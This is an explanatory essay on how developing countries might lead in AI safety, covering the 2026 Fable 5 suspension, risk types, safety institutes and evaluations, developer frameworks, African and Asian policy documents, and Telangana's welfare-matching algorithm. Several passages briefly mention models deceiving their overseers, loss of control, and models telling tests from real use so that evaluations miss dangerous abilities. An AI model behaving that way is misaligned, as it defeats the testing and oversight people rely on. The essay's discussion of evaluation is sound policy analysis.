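# AI safety leadership by developing countries: which risks matter most to them and what leading would require

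## Which countries, risks and institutions are meant

AI safety is the study and practice of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm. Most of that work happens close to the frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These companies test their own models, and a few government bodies, nearly all in rich countries, also test some of them. People use these models almost everywhere, so a developing country can come to depend on AI systems that it did not build, cannot inspect and did not help test. Researchers and officials in such countries want to help decide which dangers count and how to test for them, though they disagree about which should come first.

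The events of June 2026 illustrate this dependence. Before Anthropic released its model Fable 5, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and the company's own teams spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). On 12 June the US government, citing national security, ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model with tighter access. The company could not reliably tell foreigners from Americans in real time, according to Hindustan Times' *Why the US restricted & then restored Anthropic's most powerful AI models*, so it switched both models off for everyone. India lost access too, although it is Anthropic's second-largest market, as ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Restores Access To Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026)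 notes. Talks between the company and the US government ended the restriction on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day with a new filter.

WinBuzzer's *U.S. Order Forces Anthropic to Suspend Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) quotes Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, as saying the order showed "how irrelevant most other countries have become to AI policy". That may read too much into one episode, since Americans also lost access to the models, the outage lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's other models kept running. Still, an American company and American officials resolved the matter between themselves, and the US Commerce Secretary kept the right to reimpose the controls.

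### Developing countries, China and Singapore

"Developing country" here means a low- or middle-income country. The usual classification is the World Bank's, which is based on gross national income per head, roughly residents' total annual income divided by the population. For the year to June 2026, it classed economies at $1,135 or less as low-income, those up to $4,495 as lower-middle-income, those up to $13,935 as upper-middle-income, and those above that as high-income.

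These income lines are useful but a little arbitrary. Six countries moved up a group in July 2026, and the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) gives quite different reasons. Viet Nam had years of fast export growth. Togo moved mainly because new census results cut its population estimate by 11.7%, which raised its measured income per head. Jordan's statisticians re-estimated the size of the economy and found it nearly 10% larger than they had thought.

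Developing countries differ greatly in income, internet access and use of AI. Within the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), annual income per head is $1,220 in Myanmar, $4,910 in Indonesia and $11,670 in Malaysia, according to BusinessWorld. In low-income countries, 27% of people are online, compared with 67% worldwide, according to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026). More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, according to estimates in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with an advisory panel nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations.

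Developing countries also differ in political weight. India opened an AI safety institute in January 2025. Laos, Myanmar and East Timor have taken no part in discussions about AI safety, according to *A new writing series*, a Brookings Institution commentary (Okolo, 2025). India's achievements are therefore weak evidence of what Togo could do.

Many writers prefer the terms "Global South" or "Global Majority", which don't cover quite the same countries. Okolo and Raji define the "Global Majority" by a history of economic marginalisation and racialisation, without an income threshold.

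China would qualify by income, as an upper-middle-income country, and it calls itself a developing country, but it has its own frontier AI developers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists Qwen3, Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3.2, all from Chinese firms, alongside GPT-5 and Claude as examples of general-purpose language systems. Okolo and Raji treat China as the exception to their account of dependence and credit it with 69.7% of AI patents. China also supplies AI infrastructure to other countries. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers and practitioners who mostly work in Africa, reports that Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres.

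China is also a diplomatic sponsor. In July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Ethiopia was among the signatories, according to *Ethiopia commits to enhanced global AI cooperation with WAICO membership* (2026) from Xinhua, China's state news agency. With this much to offer and sell, China is a partner for developing countries, and sometimes they depend on it. Its record is weak evidence of what a country without frontier developers can achieve.

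Singapore is far too rich to count as a developing country, with income per head of $74,750, but it has issued 25 AI governance initiatives by Okolo's count and helps to write international guidance on testing. Poorer neighbours can use its methods and work with its experts, but they don't have its budget.

### Model, deployment and structural risk

Arguments about which AI dangers a developing country should worry about tend to mix up three kinds of risk.

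Model risk is danger that comes from what a model can do, such as help with a cyberattack or deceive its overseers. Suppose a fraudster who cannot program asks a model to find a vulnerability in a bank's payment software and write the code to exploit it. If the model can do this, every bank the fraudster can reach is at risk, whatever country it is in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities present in real software.

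Deployment risk is the danger that arises from using a system in a particular place, with its own users, institutions, languages and laws. Systems perform worse in languages that are less common in their training data, so a health worker who asks a chatbot for a child's dose of medicine in such a language might get a fluent but wrong answer, even if the same question in English would have got the right one. Deployment risk can also come from software that works as intended, and surveillance software can become more dangerous as it improves. Ugandan police said that facial recognition cameras had helped them find and arrest more than 836 suspects, and Segun and colleagues report that activists were alarmed because of the government's human rights record.

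Structural risk is danger from how AI shifts power and dependence, such as control by a few firms or states. A company in Hyderabad faces a mild form of this risk if it runs its customer service on a foreign model and loses access overnight because a foreign government ordered it. One partial remedy is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's permission. Nobody can recall such a model once it is released, which protects users from a cutoff but also lets criminals keep it. Its safeguards are also easier to remove, so a country that lowers its structural risk this way may be accepting more model risk.

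A single incident can involve all three. Segun and colleagues describe how a self-described youth organisation used ChatGPT to write comments and articles meant to sway Ghana's presidential election. The ability to produce passable political prose in bulk came from the model. The potential damage depended on Ghana's voters, media and electoral institutions. OpenAI decided to ban the accounts, and Ghanaian voters have no say over the company.

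The *International AI Safety Report 2026* instead groups risks by how harm comes about: malicious use, where somebody sets out to do harm; malfunctions, where a system fails or escapes control; and systemic risks, which result from widespread use across society and the economy. The division into model, deployment and structural risk is based on the source of the danger, so it gives a better idea of who could reduce it. Each of the report's first two classes includes risks from different sources. Malicious use includes help with biological weapons, which is mainly a model risk, and also scams and fake intimate images, where the harm depends heavily on local police, platforms and courts. Malfunctions include loss of control over an AI system, which is a model risk, and everyday unreliability, which is often a deployment risk.

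The fit is worst for structural risk. The first *International AI Safety Report* (2025) counted among its systemic risks the concentration of AI research in a few Western countries and China, and the market dominance of a few companies. The 2026 edition narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities, and its chapter on systemic risks has only two sections, on labour markets and human autonomy. Its editors say they wanted to complement assessments of AI's broader effects, including one by a UN scientific panel. That is a reasonable division of labour, but a government that takes the 2026 edition as its list of dangers will find little there about dependence on a few countries and companies.

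Segun and colleagues apply the 2025 edition's classes to Africa and have the same difficulty. They discuss the influence of American and Chinese technology companies under malicious use, although a firm that builds a data centre for profit is not really misusing AI in the ordinary sense. Other documents use the same terms with different meanings. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy also has a category of "structural risks", which Okolo and Raji describe as covering unemployment, intellectual property, gender equality and unequal access to AI.

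### Summits, institutes and evaluations

A series of international summits put AI safety on governments' agendas. The UK held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, followed by Seoul in May 2024 and Paris in February 2025. Critics including Okolo objected to how the organisers chose participants and to how few poorer countries took part. The most recent summit, and the first in a developing country, was held in New Delhi on 16–20 February 2026. The dates come from *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a briefing on the report of that name by the research institute BISI.

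AI safety institutes grew out of the same process. An AI safety institute is a public body that tests AI models and advises government on their risks, whatever its official name. Britain's institute now has "Security" in its title, and the US one dropped "safety" in 2025 when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The US institute is still the federal body responsible for evaluating frontier models, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Renames AI Consortium, Seeks New Members* (2026). An institute's most distinctive work happens before a model's release, when the developer lets the institute's staff try to break the safeguards. Institutes also do their own research and write guidance for other testers.

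Several AI safety institutes belong to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which grew out of a statement of intent at the Seoul summit. Its founding mission statement included sharing the benefits of AI "amongst countries at all stages of development". In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and the UK became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. A 2026 post by the UK's AISI, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, lists ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the US. Kenya is the only developing country on the list, although Segun and colleagues, writing in 2025, found no dedicated AI safety institute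 anywhere in Africa. India has an institute but is not listed.

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do, how it fails or what harm it may cause. The network's guidance shows roughly what the work involves. Suppose testers want to know whether a model would help a novice break into a company's computers. They first define the question and choose a benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. Then they set the conditions, such as how much computing time the model gets per answer and what counts as success, because laboratories that choose differently will get scores that cannot be compared. Next they try better instructions and tools until they are fairly sure they have seen the best the model can do. This step, called elicitation, matters because a half-hearted attempt that fails is weak evidence of what a determined criminal could get from the model.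 The testers keep logs throughout, partly to catch bugs in the test itself.

What the institutes test matters as much as how they test it. A model such as GPT-5 is one component of a system such as ChatGPT, which also includes an interface, filters and web access. Singapore's institute has written guidance on testing whole systems, which involves identifying the relevant risks, building a realistic setting and collecting data that represent actual users. The institute recommends scoring the results with a mix of fixed rules, human reviewers and AI models that grade other models' answers. This kind of test measures deployment risk much better than a test of the model alone, and the people running it need to know the place where the system will be used.

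The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which test results before a model's release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in the real world. Models have also become more likely to tell a test from ordinary use, so evaluations could miss a dangerous ability. Both problems affect everyone, including the institutes with the best access.

### What it would mean to lead

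"Leadership" in AI safety can mean at least three things, and a country can manage one without the others.

Leadership can mean setting the agenda by getting other governments and companies to discuss the risks a country cares about. Hosting a summit and publishing a regional strategy with its own list of dangers are two ways to do this. Joining an organisation that somebody else designed, as Ethiopia did in Shanghai, may be sensible policy, but it is not yet leadership.

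Leadership can also mean producing evidence that outsiders rely on, such as test results, datasets or incident records. If a developer or a foreign institute changes its view of a model because of a test run in Nairobi, Kenya has led in this sense, even without a summit. Most governments are far from this. Only 26.8% of the states that Segun and colleagues examined showed any concrete activity on the safety, accuracy or reliability of AI.

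In its most demanding sense, leadership means getting a developer or another government to adopt commitments that change its behavior. The US government did this in June 2026. According to the Hindustan Times, by the time it lifted its order, Anthropic had added a safeguard against the bypass that had caused the alarm, promised to report malicious activity and agreed to work with officials on protocols for future models. The US government used its legal power over the company. A government without that power needs other leverage, perhaps its market, its data, its votes in international bodies or an alliance with countries in the same position.

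## What frontier developers test for and what developing-country governments ask for

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google each publish a safety framework, a document that lists the dangers the company looks for in its most capable models, the precautions it promises to take if it finds them, and when it would hold a model back. Governments of developing countries mostly write about AI in national strategies, draft laws and speeches. The strategies are mainly about what a country hopes to gain from AI, so officials who left out a danger did not necessarily think it minor.

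### The developers' thresholds

The three frameworks cover many of the same risks. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025) tracks three abilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research by automating it. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) covers all three, along with nuclear and radiological weapons. It also covers manipulation, the use of a model to change many people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy covers chemical and biological weapons and automated AI research. All three companies also study loss of control, in which a model acts against its overseers' wishes and they cannot stop it. A danger level for loss of control is harder to define, and Google DeepMind calls its attempt exploratory.

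A threshold is a level of ability, defined in advance, at which the company must take extra precautions. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches High for biology if it can meaningfully help someone with only basic technical training make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI tests its models for this before release, and an internal group reviews the results and advises the company's leaders. If a model reaches High, OpenAI must have safeguards before releasing it, such as filters on dangerous answers, monitoring of accounts and protection against theft of the model. If a model reaches Critical, OpenAI must also have safeguards during development.

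In July 2025 OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definite evidence that the system could help a novice do serious harm. Anthropic had taken a similar step with Claude Opus 4 two months earlier. Both companies released their systems with added safeguards, so crossing a threshold doesn't necessarily keep a model off the market.

OpenAI limits its framework to severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Kenya produces less than $200 billion a year, so a disaster that wiped out a full year of its output would not meet the economic threshold, though it would probably meet the one for deaths and injuries. Everyday harms fall far below the framework's definition of severe harm. *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) gives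 the example of a credit-scoring system that quietly shuts informal workers out of borrowing.

Developers do test for some smaller harms. For instance, the system cards they publish with new models often include results on social bias. A bad result may embarrass the company, but the frameworks don't require precautions in response.

Companies also write these rules themselves and can change them. The first version of OpenAI's framework, from December 2023, included persuasion as a risk category, but OpenAI dropped it in April 2025. Google added its manipulation category five months later. A government worried about election propaganda would have found that risk covered in OpenAI's framework in 2024 and in Google's in 2026.

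Governments close to the developers test for much the same dangers. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that the US institute announced agreements in May 2026 to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to its existing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. A presidential order in June set up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the US government up to 30 days' access to their models before release.

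### African strategies and speeches

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) examines how African governments weigh AI's benefits against its risks. It draws on 35 speeches, press releases and public statements issued between 2023 and 2026 by ten countries and the African Union, as well as the African Union's AI strategy and a set of national strategies and policy frameworks. The national documents come from twelve countries according to the paper's introduction, but thirteen according to its method section and results table.

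They read each document in full and rated it by hand. They had considered using software to sort the documents by topic, but the documents were too few and too varied in length and type. They rated the strategies on four things: tone (enthusiastic, instrumental or cautious), emphasis on development, prominence of safety, and specificity about institutions, monitoring and enforcement. They sorted the speakers into "Development Champions", who talk mostly about growth, "Governance Advocates", who give more weight to ethics and regulation, and "Strategic Balancers", who do a good deal of both.

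Iluobe and Selvan also divide safety into two categories. "Proximate" safety covers disinformation, surveillance, bias, cybercrime and similar harms from existing systems. "Structural" safety covers the concentration of power, the weakening of democratic accountability, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Their "structural" category is broader than structural risk as defined earlier because it includes loss of control, which is a model risk.

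Every strategy got the top rating for development. Safety ratings varied, and six of the thirteen countries (Côte d'Ivoire, Senegal, Egypt, Zambia, Benin and Mauritania) got the lowest. The table gives the safety ratings for some contrasting cases.

| Government | Safety in its strategy | Safety in its speeches | Type of speaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | High | High | Governance Advocate |
| Nigeria | High | Medium | Strategic Balancer |
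| Kenya | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| African Union | Medium-high | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| South Africa | Medium | Medium-high | Governance Advocate |
| Ethiopia | Medium-high | Low | Development Champion |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Low | Low | Development Champion |

Morocco is the most cautious, and the only government whose speeches got less than the top rating for development. Côte d'Ivoire is enthusiastic in both kinds of document and says little about risk in either. Ethiopia is the oddest case, because officials wrote a strategy with a fair amount about safety while Prime Minister Abiy Ahmed told the public, "Our slumber worries me more than AI". The difference between the two ratings suggests that a country's place on such a scale depends a lot on which documents one reads.

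When African governments do discuss risk, they mostly discuss disinformation, data privacy, biased algorithms, cybersecurity and lost jobs. Nigeria's strategy also includes a formal framework for assessing risks. Iluobe and Selvan conclude that governments largely ignore structural dangers, and in their closing section they write that strategies seem to give these dangers no attention at all. That last claim is too strong, because by their own account Kenya's strategy deals with "data colonialism" and the power of platforms, which both concern dependence on foreign companies. They treat these as near-term concerns, but counting them as structural would change their finding for Kenya. Their conclusion is more convincing for frontier AI and loss of control, which seem to be nearly absent from the strategies.

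The ratings are also rough. The paper reports no check on whether a second reader would have given the same ones. The 35 documents come from eleven issuers, an average of about three each, so one unusual speech could shift a rating. The sample includes only occasions when AI was the main subject, and it leaves out some material for reasons of language. Every strategy except Mauritania's got the same mark for specificity, so that measure barely separates the countries. The broad pattern, that governments put development first and treat safety unevenly, appears in enough documents to be believable. Small differences, such as South Africa's "medium" against Kenya's "medium-high", probably don't mean much.

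The 26.8% figure from Segun and colleagues, cited earlier, is based on the 2024 edition of the Global Index on Responsible AI, for which researchers looked for evidence of activity in 19 areas across 138 countries. In the area called "Safety, Accuracy and Reliability", they found evidence in 11 of the 41 African countries covered. Africa had the lowest average score of any region in this area.

A country could qualify through government frameworks, government actions or the work of non-state actors, so one university or charity could be enough even if the government had done nothing. Only Kenya had evidence of all three, and part of that evidence was a passage in its Digital Masterplan about the need for a future AI plan that would make systems safe. But the index relies on published evidence, so it misses unpublished work, and it predates Kenya's 2025 AI strategy. The figure is a reasonable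 sign that little was going on, but it doesn't measure how many governments were active.

Neither study can show what governments do. A ministry can promise a regulator and never fund it, and Iluobe and Selvan warn that strategies often describe more than a government could soon carry out. Officials also have little reason to list dangers they create themselves, so a strategy could get a high rating for safety and still leave these out. Segun and colleagues found that very few African strategies and policy guides deal with AI in defence and security, although autonomous drones are already used for counter-terrorism on the continent. In Zimbabwe, activists fear that facial recognition cameras in Bulawayo will be used for surveillance.

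### India, Brazil and Southeast Asia

Some governments outside Africa come closer to the developers' concerns. India's AI Governance Guidelines, which its IT ministry published in November 2025, list malicious use, discrimination, failures of transparency, systemic risks, loss of control and threats to national security. The list includes all three kinds of risk. The ministry chose to rely on existing laws for now, and one of the guidelines' seven principles is "innovation over restraint". It also recommended a national database of AI incidents and a way of classifying risks based on evidence of harm in India, which would help officials decide for themselves which risks matter.

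The version of Brazil's AI bill that the Senate passed in December 2024 classifies AI systems mainly by use. It would ban a few uses, including social scoring by the state, and set extra requirements for systems in areas such as hiring, education and criminal investigation. People could demand an explanation and human review of decisions about them. Most of this concerns deployment risk, but the Senate's version also includes duties for developers of general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk. A bill is better evidence of a government's priorities than a speech, because companies would have to obey it and therefore lobby against the parts they dislike.

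Indonesia's national AI strategy names health, public administration, education and research, food security, and mobility and smart cities as its priorities. It dates from 2020, before ChatGPT, so it could hardly have addressed today's models. ASEAN's Guide on AI Governance and Ethics (2024) has a section on generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or sound. The risks it covers include false answers, disinformation, deepfakes, fraud, leaks of private data, copyright infringement and bias. ASEAN's members include high-income Singapore, so the guide doesn't represent developing countries alone.

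### The statements in Geneva

The UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026, let governments say what they wanted from others. The UN's transcript of the safety session, *Thematic discussion 3*, comes from speech-recognition software, so its exact wording may be unreliable.

Pakistan's delegate said that a small number of states and firms set the standards for trustworthy AI, and that all countries should develop them as equals under the United Nations because safety depends partly on language, culture and local conditions. The delegate also said that rules that let different national systems work together should not become a way for a few countries to bind everyone else, and that the ability to test AI is part of safety because a country cannot trust systems it cannot assess. In a speech the day before, the country's IT minister had asked for investment in shared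 computing resources and open-source models, according to Pakistan's Ministry of IT and Telecommunication (2026).

South Africa's delegate welcomed the growing awareness of bias, misinformation and cyber threats, and credited existing frameworks from the OECD, the EU and others with setting a shared baseline, but complained that rules are fragmented and that technology moves faster than policy. Orembo reports that South Africa also demanded frameworks that reflect the realities of developing countries. That demand isn't in the transcript, but the transcript may be missing a passage near the end of the speech, where it jumps between two unconnected sentences.

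Costa Rica's science minister, who co-chaired the session, argued that "concentration of infrastructure becomes concentration of evidence". Whoever has the computing power has more influence over which risks people measure and in which languages. She said that American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions 35, and the rest of the world 13. She proposed that countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, incident reporting and multilingual testing methods before the next dialogue in 2027. The World Bank has classed Costa Rica as high-income since 2025, so it is no longer a developing country in the sense used here. But Pakistan's delegate made a very similar argument, and Bangladesh's delegate also objected to standards that a few countries develop and many must apply.

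These delegates asked mainly for a say in deciding what counts as safe and for the means to check it. They said much less about which abilities a developer should test for. That may be partly because the organisers had asked about making national approaches compatible. A speech of a few minutes on that subject is not evidence that Pakistan doesn't care about biological weapons.

The larger bodies put development ahead of safety more openly. Speaking for the Group of 77 and China, a UN bloc of more than 130 mostly developing countries, Uruguay called AI "first and foremost, a development issue" (Group of 77, 2026). It asked for permanent support for building skills and institutions, voluntary financing for that work, a dialogue that leads to practical projects, and better coordination within the UN. It mentioned safety briefly near the end of the statement and said that countries need concrete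 help to put such principles into practice. South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, used almost the same words about development in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It also warned that poorer countries could become dependent on foreign AI trained on their own national data.

The written consultations before the meeting showed a similar pattern. They drew more than 1,500 submissions, and Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. This result covers all governments, including rich ones. A UN meeting is also a natural place to ask for money and training, so what governments request there may not reflect what worries them most at home.

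### Where the lists overlap

The table compares the developers' frameworks with the government documents and statements described above. "Threshold" means that a company has set a level of ability that triggers precautions.

| Risk | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Developing-country governments | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical weapons | Thresholds at all three | Not among the main concerns in African strategies or the Geneva statements | Little |
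| Automated AI research | Thresholds at all three | Not among the main concerns in African strategies or the Geneva statements | Little |
| Loss of control | All three study it | In India's guidelines, nearly absent from African strategies | Partial |
| Cyberattack | Thresholds at OpenAI and Google, tests at Anthropic | Common in African strategies, also in India's guidelines and Bangladesh's statement | Strong |
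| Manipulation and disinformation | Threshold at Google, dropped by OpenAI in 2025 | Common in African strategies, also in ASEAN's guide | Partial |
| Fraud and impersonation | Rules for users and account bans, no threshold | In ASEAN's guide | Partial |
| Bias and unfair decisions | Some tests, no threshold | Common in African strategies, central to Brazil's bill | Partial |
| Lost jobs | No threshold | Common in African strategies | Little |
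| Dependence on foreign technology | No threshold | Kenya's strategy, South Centre's statement | None |

Cyberattack is the clearest shared concern, but the two sides have different targets in mind. One of OpenAI's tests for its High threshold is whether a model could automate a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. Segun and colleagues worry about AI programming tools that find flaws in government websites with weak security. A model could fall short of OpenAI's threshold and still be able to break into a badly defended ministry's systems.

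Tests for catastrophic abilities are also unlikely to catch a model's usefulness for small-scale fraud. Criminals in Ghana use deepfakes to impersonate people's relatives in mobile-money scams, according to Segun and colleagues. Each theft is small, and a model needs no exceptional ability to help with it. The developer's main defence is to notice the misuse and close the account, as OpenAI did with the accounts behind the Ghanaian election comments. This depends on the company watching for abuse in Ghana, and it doesn't work against a fraudster who runs an open-weight model on his own computer, because he doesn't need an account.

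## The case for putting harms from deployed systems first

Liz Orembo works for the research group Research ICT Africa and sits on the technical committee developing Kenya's AI policy. She accepts that models able to deceive people or help with biological attacks deserve serious attention. But she objects that international safety work mostly measures these model risks, while far more ordinary technologies already threaten livelihoods in Africa. Segun and colleagues hold a similar view, and the first point of their action plan is to protect the human rights of the people most vulnerable to AI's social and economic harms.

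### How a well-tested model can still do harm

Suppose a lender in Nairobi uses a language model to help decide who gets a loan. Testers have found that the model won't help anyone build a weapon and doesn't try to deceive its overseers. But the lender can't learn from those tests whether the model will turn down market traders because they have no payslips. The model hasn't changed since the tests, but it now works from the lender's records, and its answers affect people the testers never considered. Orembo calls risk "relational" for this reason.

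Many safety measures rely on disclosure. A company might publish a transparency report, or a law might class a system as high-risk and require the company to document it. Once something has gone wrong, disclosure helps the trader only if a journalist reads the report, a data protection authority can investigate and a court can order the lender to stop. She also needs records that show what happened to her. Orembo argues that safety frameworks take all this for granted, along with reliable electricity and internet access.

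Segun and colleagues describe several of these gaps. Many African states have data protection laws but enforce them poorly, which leaves room for predatory lenders. Power cuts can shut down a diagnostic tool while a clinic is using it. In places that officials rarely reach, there may be nobody to contradict a false rumour. Segun and colleagues therefore think that AI's risks could be more severe in Africa even though fewer people there use it. These mechanisms are plausible, but the evidence for each is an example or two. A better test would compare the harm the same system does in countries with strong and weak institutions.

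The disagreement is about attention and money, since few people would dispute that a model can pass a biosecurity test and still assess borrowers badly. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading AI conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5% of the total to 6.4% and overtook ethics papers. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of the ethics papers.

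The definitions partly explain that gap. Each paper got only one label, and the ethics label covered harm to people and groups, such as discrimination and loss of privacy. A paper about biased lending would normally count as ethics, even if its authors thought of it as safety research. Silva also found that about 94% of the safety papers relied on automated metrics. That result is more informative than the gap because the definitions did not require automated metrics, which are a poor way to find out what happened to a borrower.

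The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presented a preliminary report in Geneva in July 2026. By Orembo's account, the panel found that AI's risks fall disproportionately on developing countries because of their structural vulnerabilities, limited AI infrastructure and dependence on foreign technology. The panel also warned that AI systems are least predictable in places with few resources, citing examples such as systems that mistranslated antibiotics as insecticides.

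This finding supports Orembo's view less than it might seem to, because it gives poorer countries' governments a reason to care about AI safety without showing which risks they should put first. Dependence on foreign technology is a structural risk, so someone who wants to put computing power and local models first could cite the same finding. And if poorer countries are more exposed to AI's risks in general, they may also be more exposed to an AI-assisted attack on a bank.

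### Samagra Vedika in Telangana

The south Indian state of Telangana has more than 30 million people, and most of them can buy subsidised food with a ration card. To qualify, a family must have an income below 150,000 rupees a year (about $1,800) in the countryside or 200,000 rupees in a city, own no four-wheeled vehicle, and have no member with a regular job or a business such as a shop. Officials used to check this by visiting homes and inspecting documents. In 2016 the state began piloting Samagra Vedika, a system that combines records from up to 30 government databases into a profile of each person. By 2018 most of the state's welfare schemes used it.

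The journalists Tapasya and Kumar Sambhav and the lawyer Divij Joshi investigated the system for more than a year and reported their findings in Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024). Amnesty International (2024) separately explained the system's technique, called entity resolution, although the supplier, Posidex Technologies, keeps the details secret.

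The databases record names and addresses inconsistently, so a search for identical entries would miss many true matches. Telangana had more than 380 million records, roughly a dozen for every resident. Entity resolution software first cleans the records and discards pairs that clearly don't match, because comparing every record with every other would take too long. It then scores each remaining pair on how likely the two records are to describe the same person, using details such as name, address, father's name and date of birth, and groups the matching records. If a family's profile breaks an eligibility rule, for example because it includes a car, Samagra Vedika tags the family as ineligible.

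Bismillah Bee, a widow of 67, peels garlic for a living and shares three rooms in a Hyderabad slum with 12 relatives. Her husband, Syed Ali, pulled a rickshaw, but the software matched him with a car owner called Syed Hyder Ali. With a card, the couple could buy up to 12 kilograms of rice for 12 rupees, rice that costs about 480 rupees at market price.

Officials could overrule the software if they gave reasons and evidence. In practice, Bee had to prove she did not own a car, and nobody came to her home to check. The state had cancelled her card in 2016, and officials left her renewal application pending for four years before rejecting it in 2021, while her husband was dying of cancer. With help from a charity, she traced the car's registration number to its real owner. Officials accepted that the match was wrong, then told her that her family earned too much, which was also untrue, according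 to the reporters.

The number of families who had the same experience is harder to establish. Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected 142,086 new applications, both without notice. Samagra Vedika can't explain all of these decisions, since the state didn't use it before 2016. Some families also had other problems. The Caravan described one whose fingerprints repeatedly failed at the ration shop in 2019, after which the dealer said their card was no longer valid.

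The best figures come from a court case. The activist SQ Masood challenged the cancellations, but the Telangana High Court refused to hear him. He appealed to India's Supreme Court, which on 27 April 2022 ordered the state to check all of the about 1.9 million cancelled cards through field visits, according to The News Minute. The judges said the state should have been more careful. By July, 491,899 people had applied for a check, and officials had approved 15,471 (7.5%) of the 205,734 applications they had processed.

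The figures are not enough to support the reporters' conclusion that at least 7.5% of the rejected cards were rejected wrongly. Only about a quarter of the cancelled cards led to an application, and families who knew they qualified were probably more likely to apply. Other eligible families may never have heard about the checks. But when officials reviewed applications, they found more than 15,000 families eligible, and they still had about 286,000 applications to review.

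The state had said that the software linked a vehicle or house to the wrong person in fewer than 5% of cases. This could be true even if many of the families who lost their cards were eligible. Suppose 1,000 families have cards, and 50 of them secretly own a car. The software finds 45 of those 50 and wrongly links a car to 19 of the other 950 families. Its 24 mistakes in 1,000 cases are an error rate of 2.4%. But 64 families lose their cards, and 19 of them, about 30%, do not own a car.

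Engineers can reduce this kind of mistake by requiring a closer match, but then more ineligible car owners will keep their cards. David Nolan, a researcher at Amnesty, told the reporters that a government has to show that such software saves money, which gives it a reason to catch as many ineligible families as possible, even if it wrongly excludes more people.

Telangana's officials did have a real problem to solve, though. Jayesh Ranjan, the senior official in the state's IT department, said that the old home visits depended on officials' discretion and led to corruption. *Implementation of Aasara Pensions as a DBT Scheme*, a report by India's Comptroller and Auditor General on a separate Telangana pension scheme, found that the state had paid 11.75 billion rupees to about 202,000 people whom its own department had already marked for exclusion. The auditors criticised the state for having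 no way to check applications against other databases, such as vehicle records. A later audit found that rice worth 1.35 billion rupees had gone to 83,545 people who were ineligible or dead, according to Hyderabad Mail. So there is a case for matching records, and the families' strongest complaint is that the state acted on the matches without telling them or giving them a quick way to object.

Outsiders could not check the software either. The state refused to release the source code, saying Posidex had rights over it. Amnesty tried to audit the system but couldn't get access. The journalists had to rely on interviews, bidding records and requests under India's Right to Information Act.

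India has a freedom-of-information law, a Supreme Court willing to rule against a state government and reporters who could spend a year on one story. But six years still passed between the cancellation of Bee's card and the court's order. In November 2023 the High Court found two other petitioners eligible, including Maher Bee, whose family supposedly owned a car although her husband has a paralysed leg and cannot drive. They still had to wait for the state to issue new cards, according to The Reporters' Collective. A family in a country without these institutions would probably have waited longer, and its case might never have become public.

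Telangana has since elected a new government, which invited applications for new ration cards in January 2024 while still using the same technology, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). It later sent teams door to door to verify applicants' details, as The Siasat Daily's *Telangana to verify new ration card applications door-to-door* describes. According to Deccan Chronicle, the state approved 203,156 new cards after a round of applications that opened in January 2025, bringing the total to about 9.2 million. More than 10.5 million families had cards by July 2026, according to the newspaper's *Telangana Govt To Distribute 1.05cr Smart Ration Cards to Beneficiaries in Aug* (2026). These totals don't show how many of the new cards went to families who had wrongly lost their old ones.

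The government still plans to use automated profiling. In May 2026 the chief minister, Revanth Reddy, ordered a single welfare card for all schemes, with an AI system to track everything each person receives. He wants it to identify ineligible people and to "eliminate human interface", according to Asianet Newsable's *Telangana to Launch AI-based Unified Card for All Welfare Schemes*. Less contact with officials might reduce bribery, but it would also remove the people who could have checked Bismillah Bee's home and seen that there was no car.

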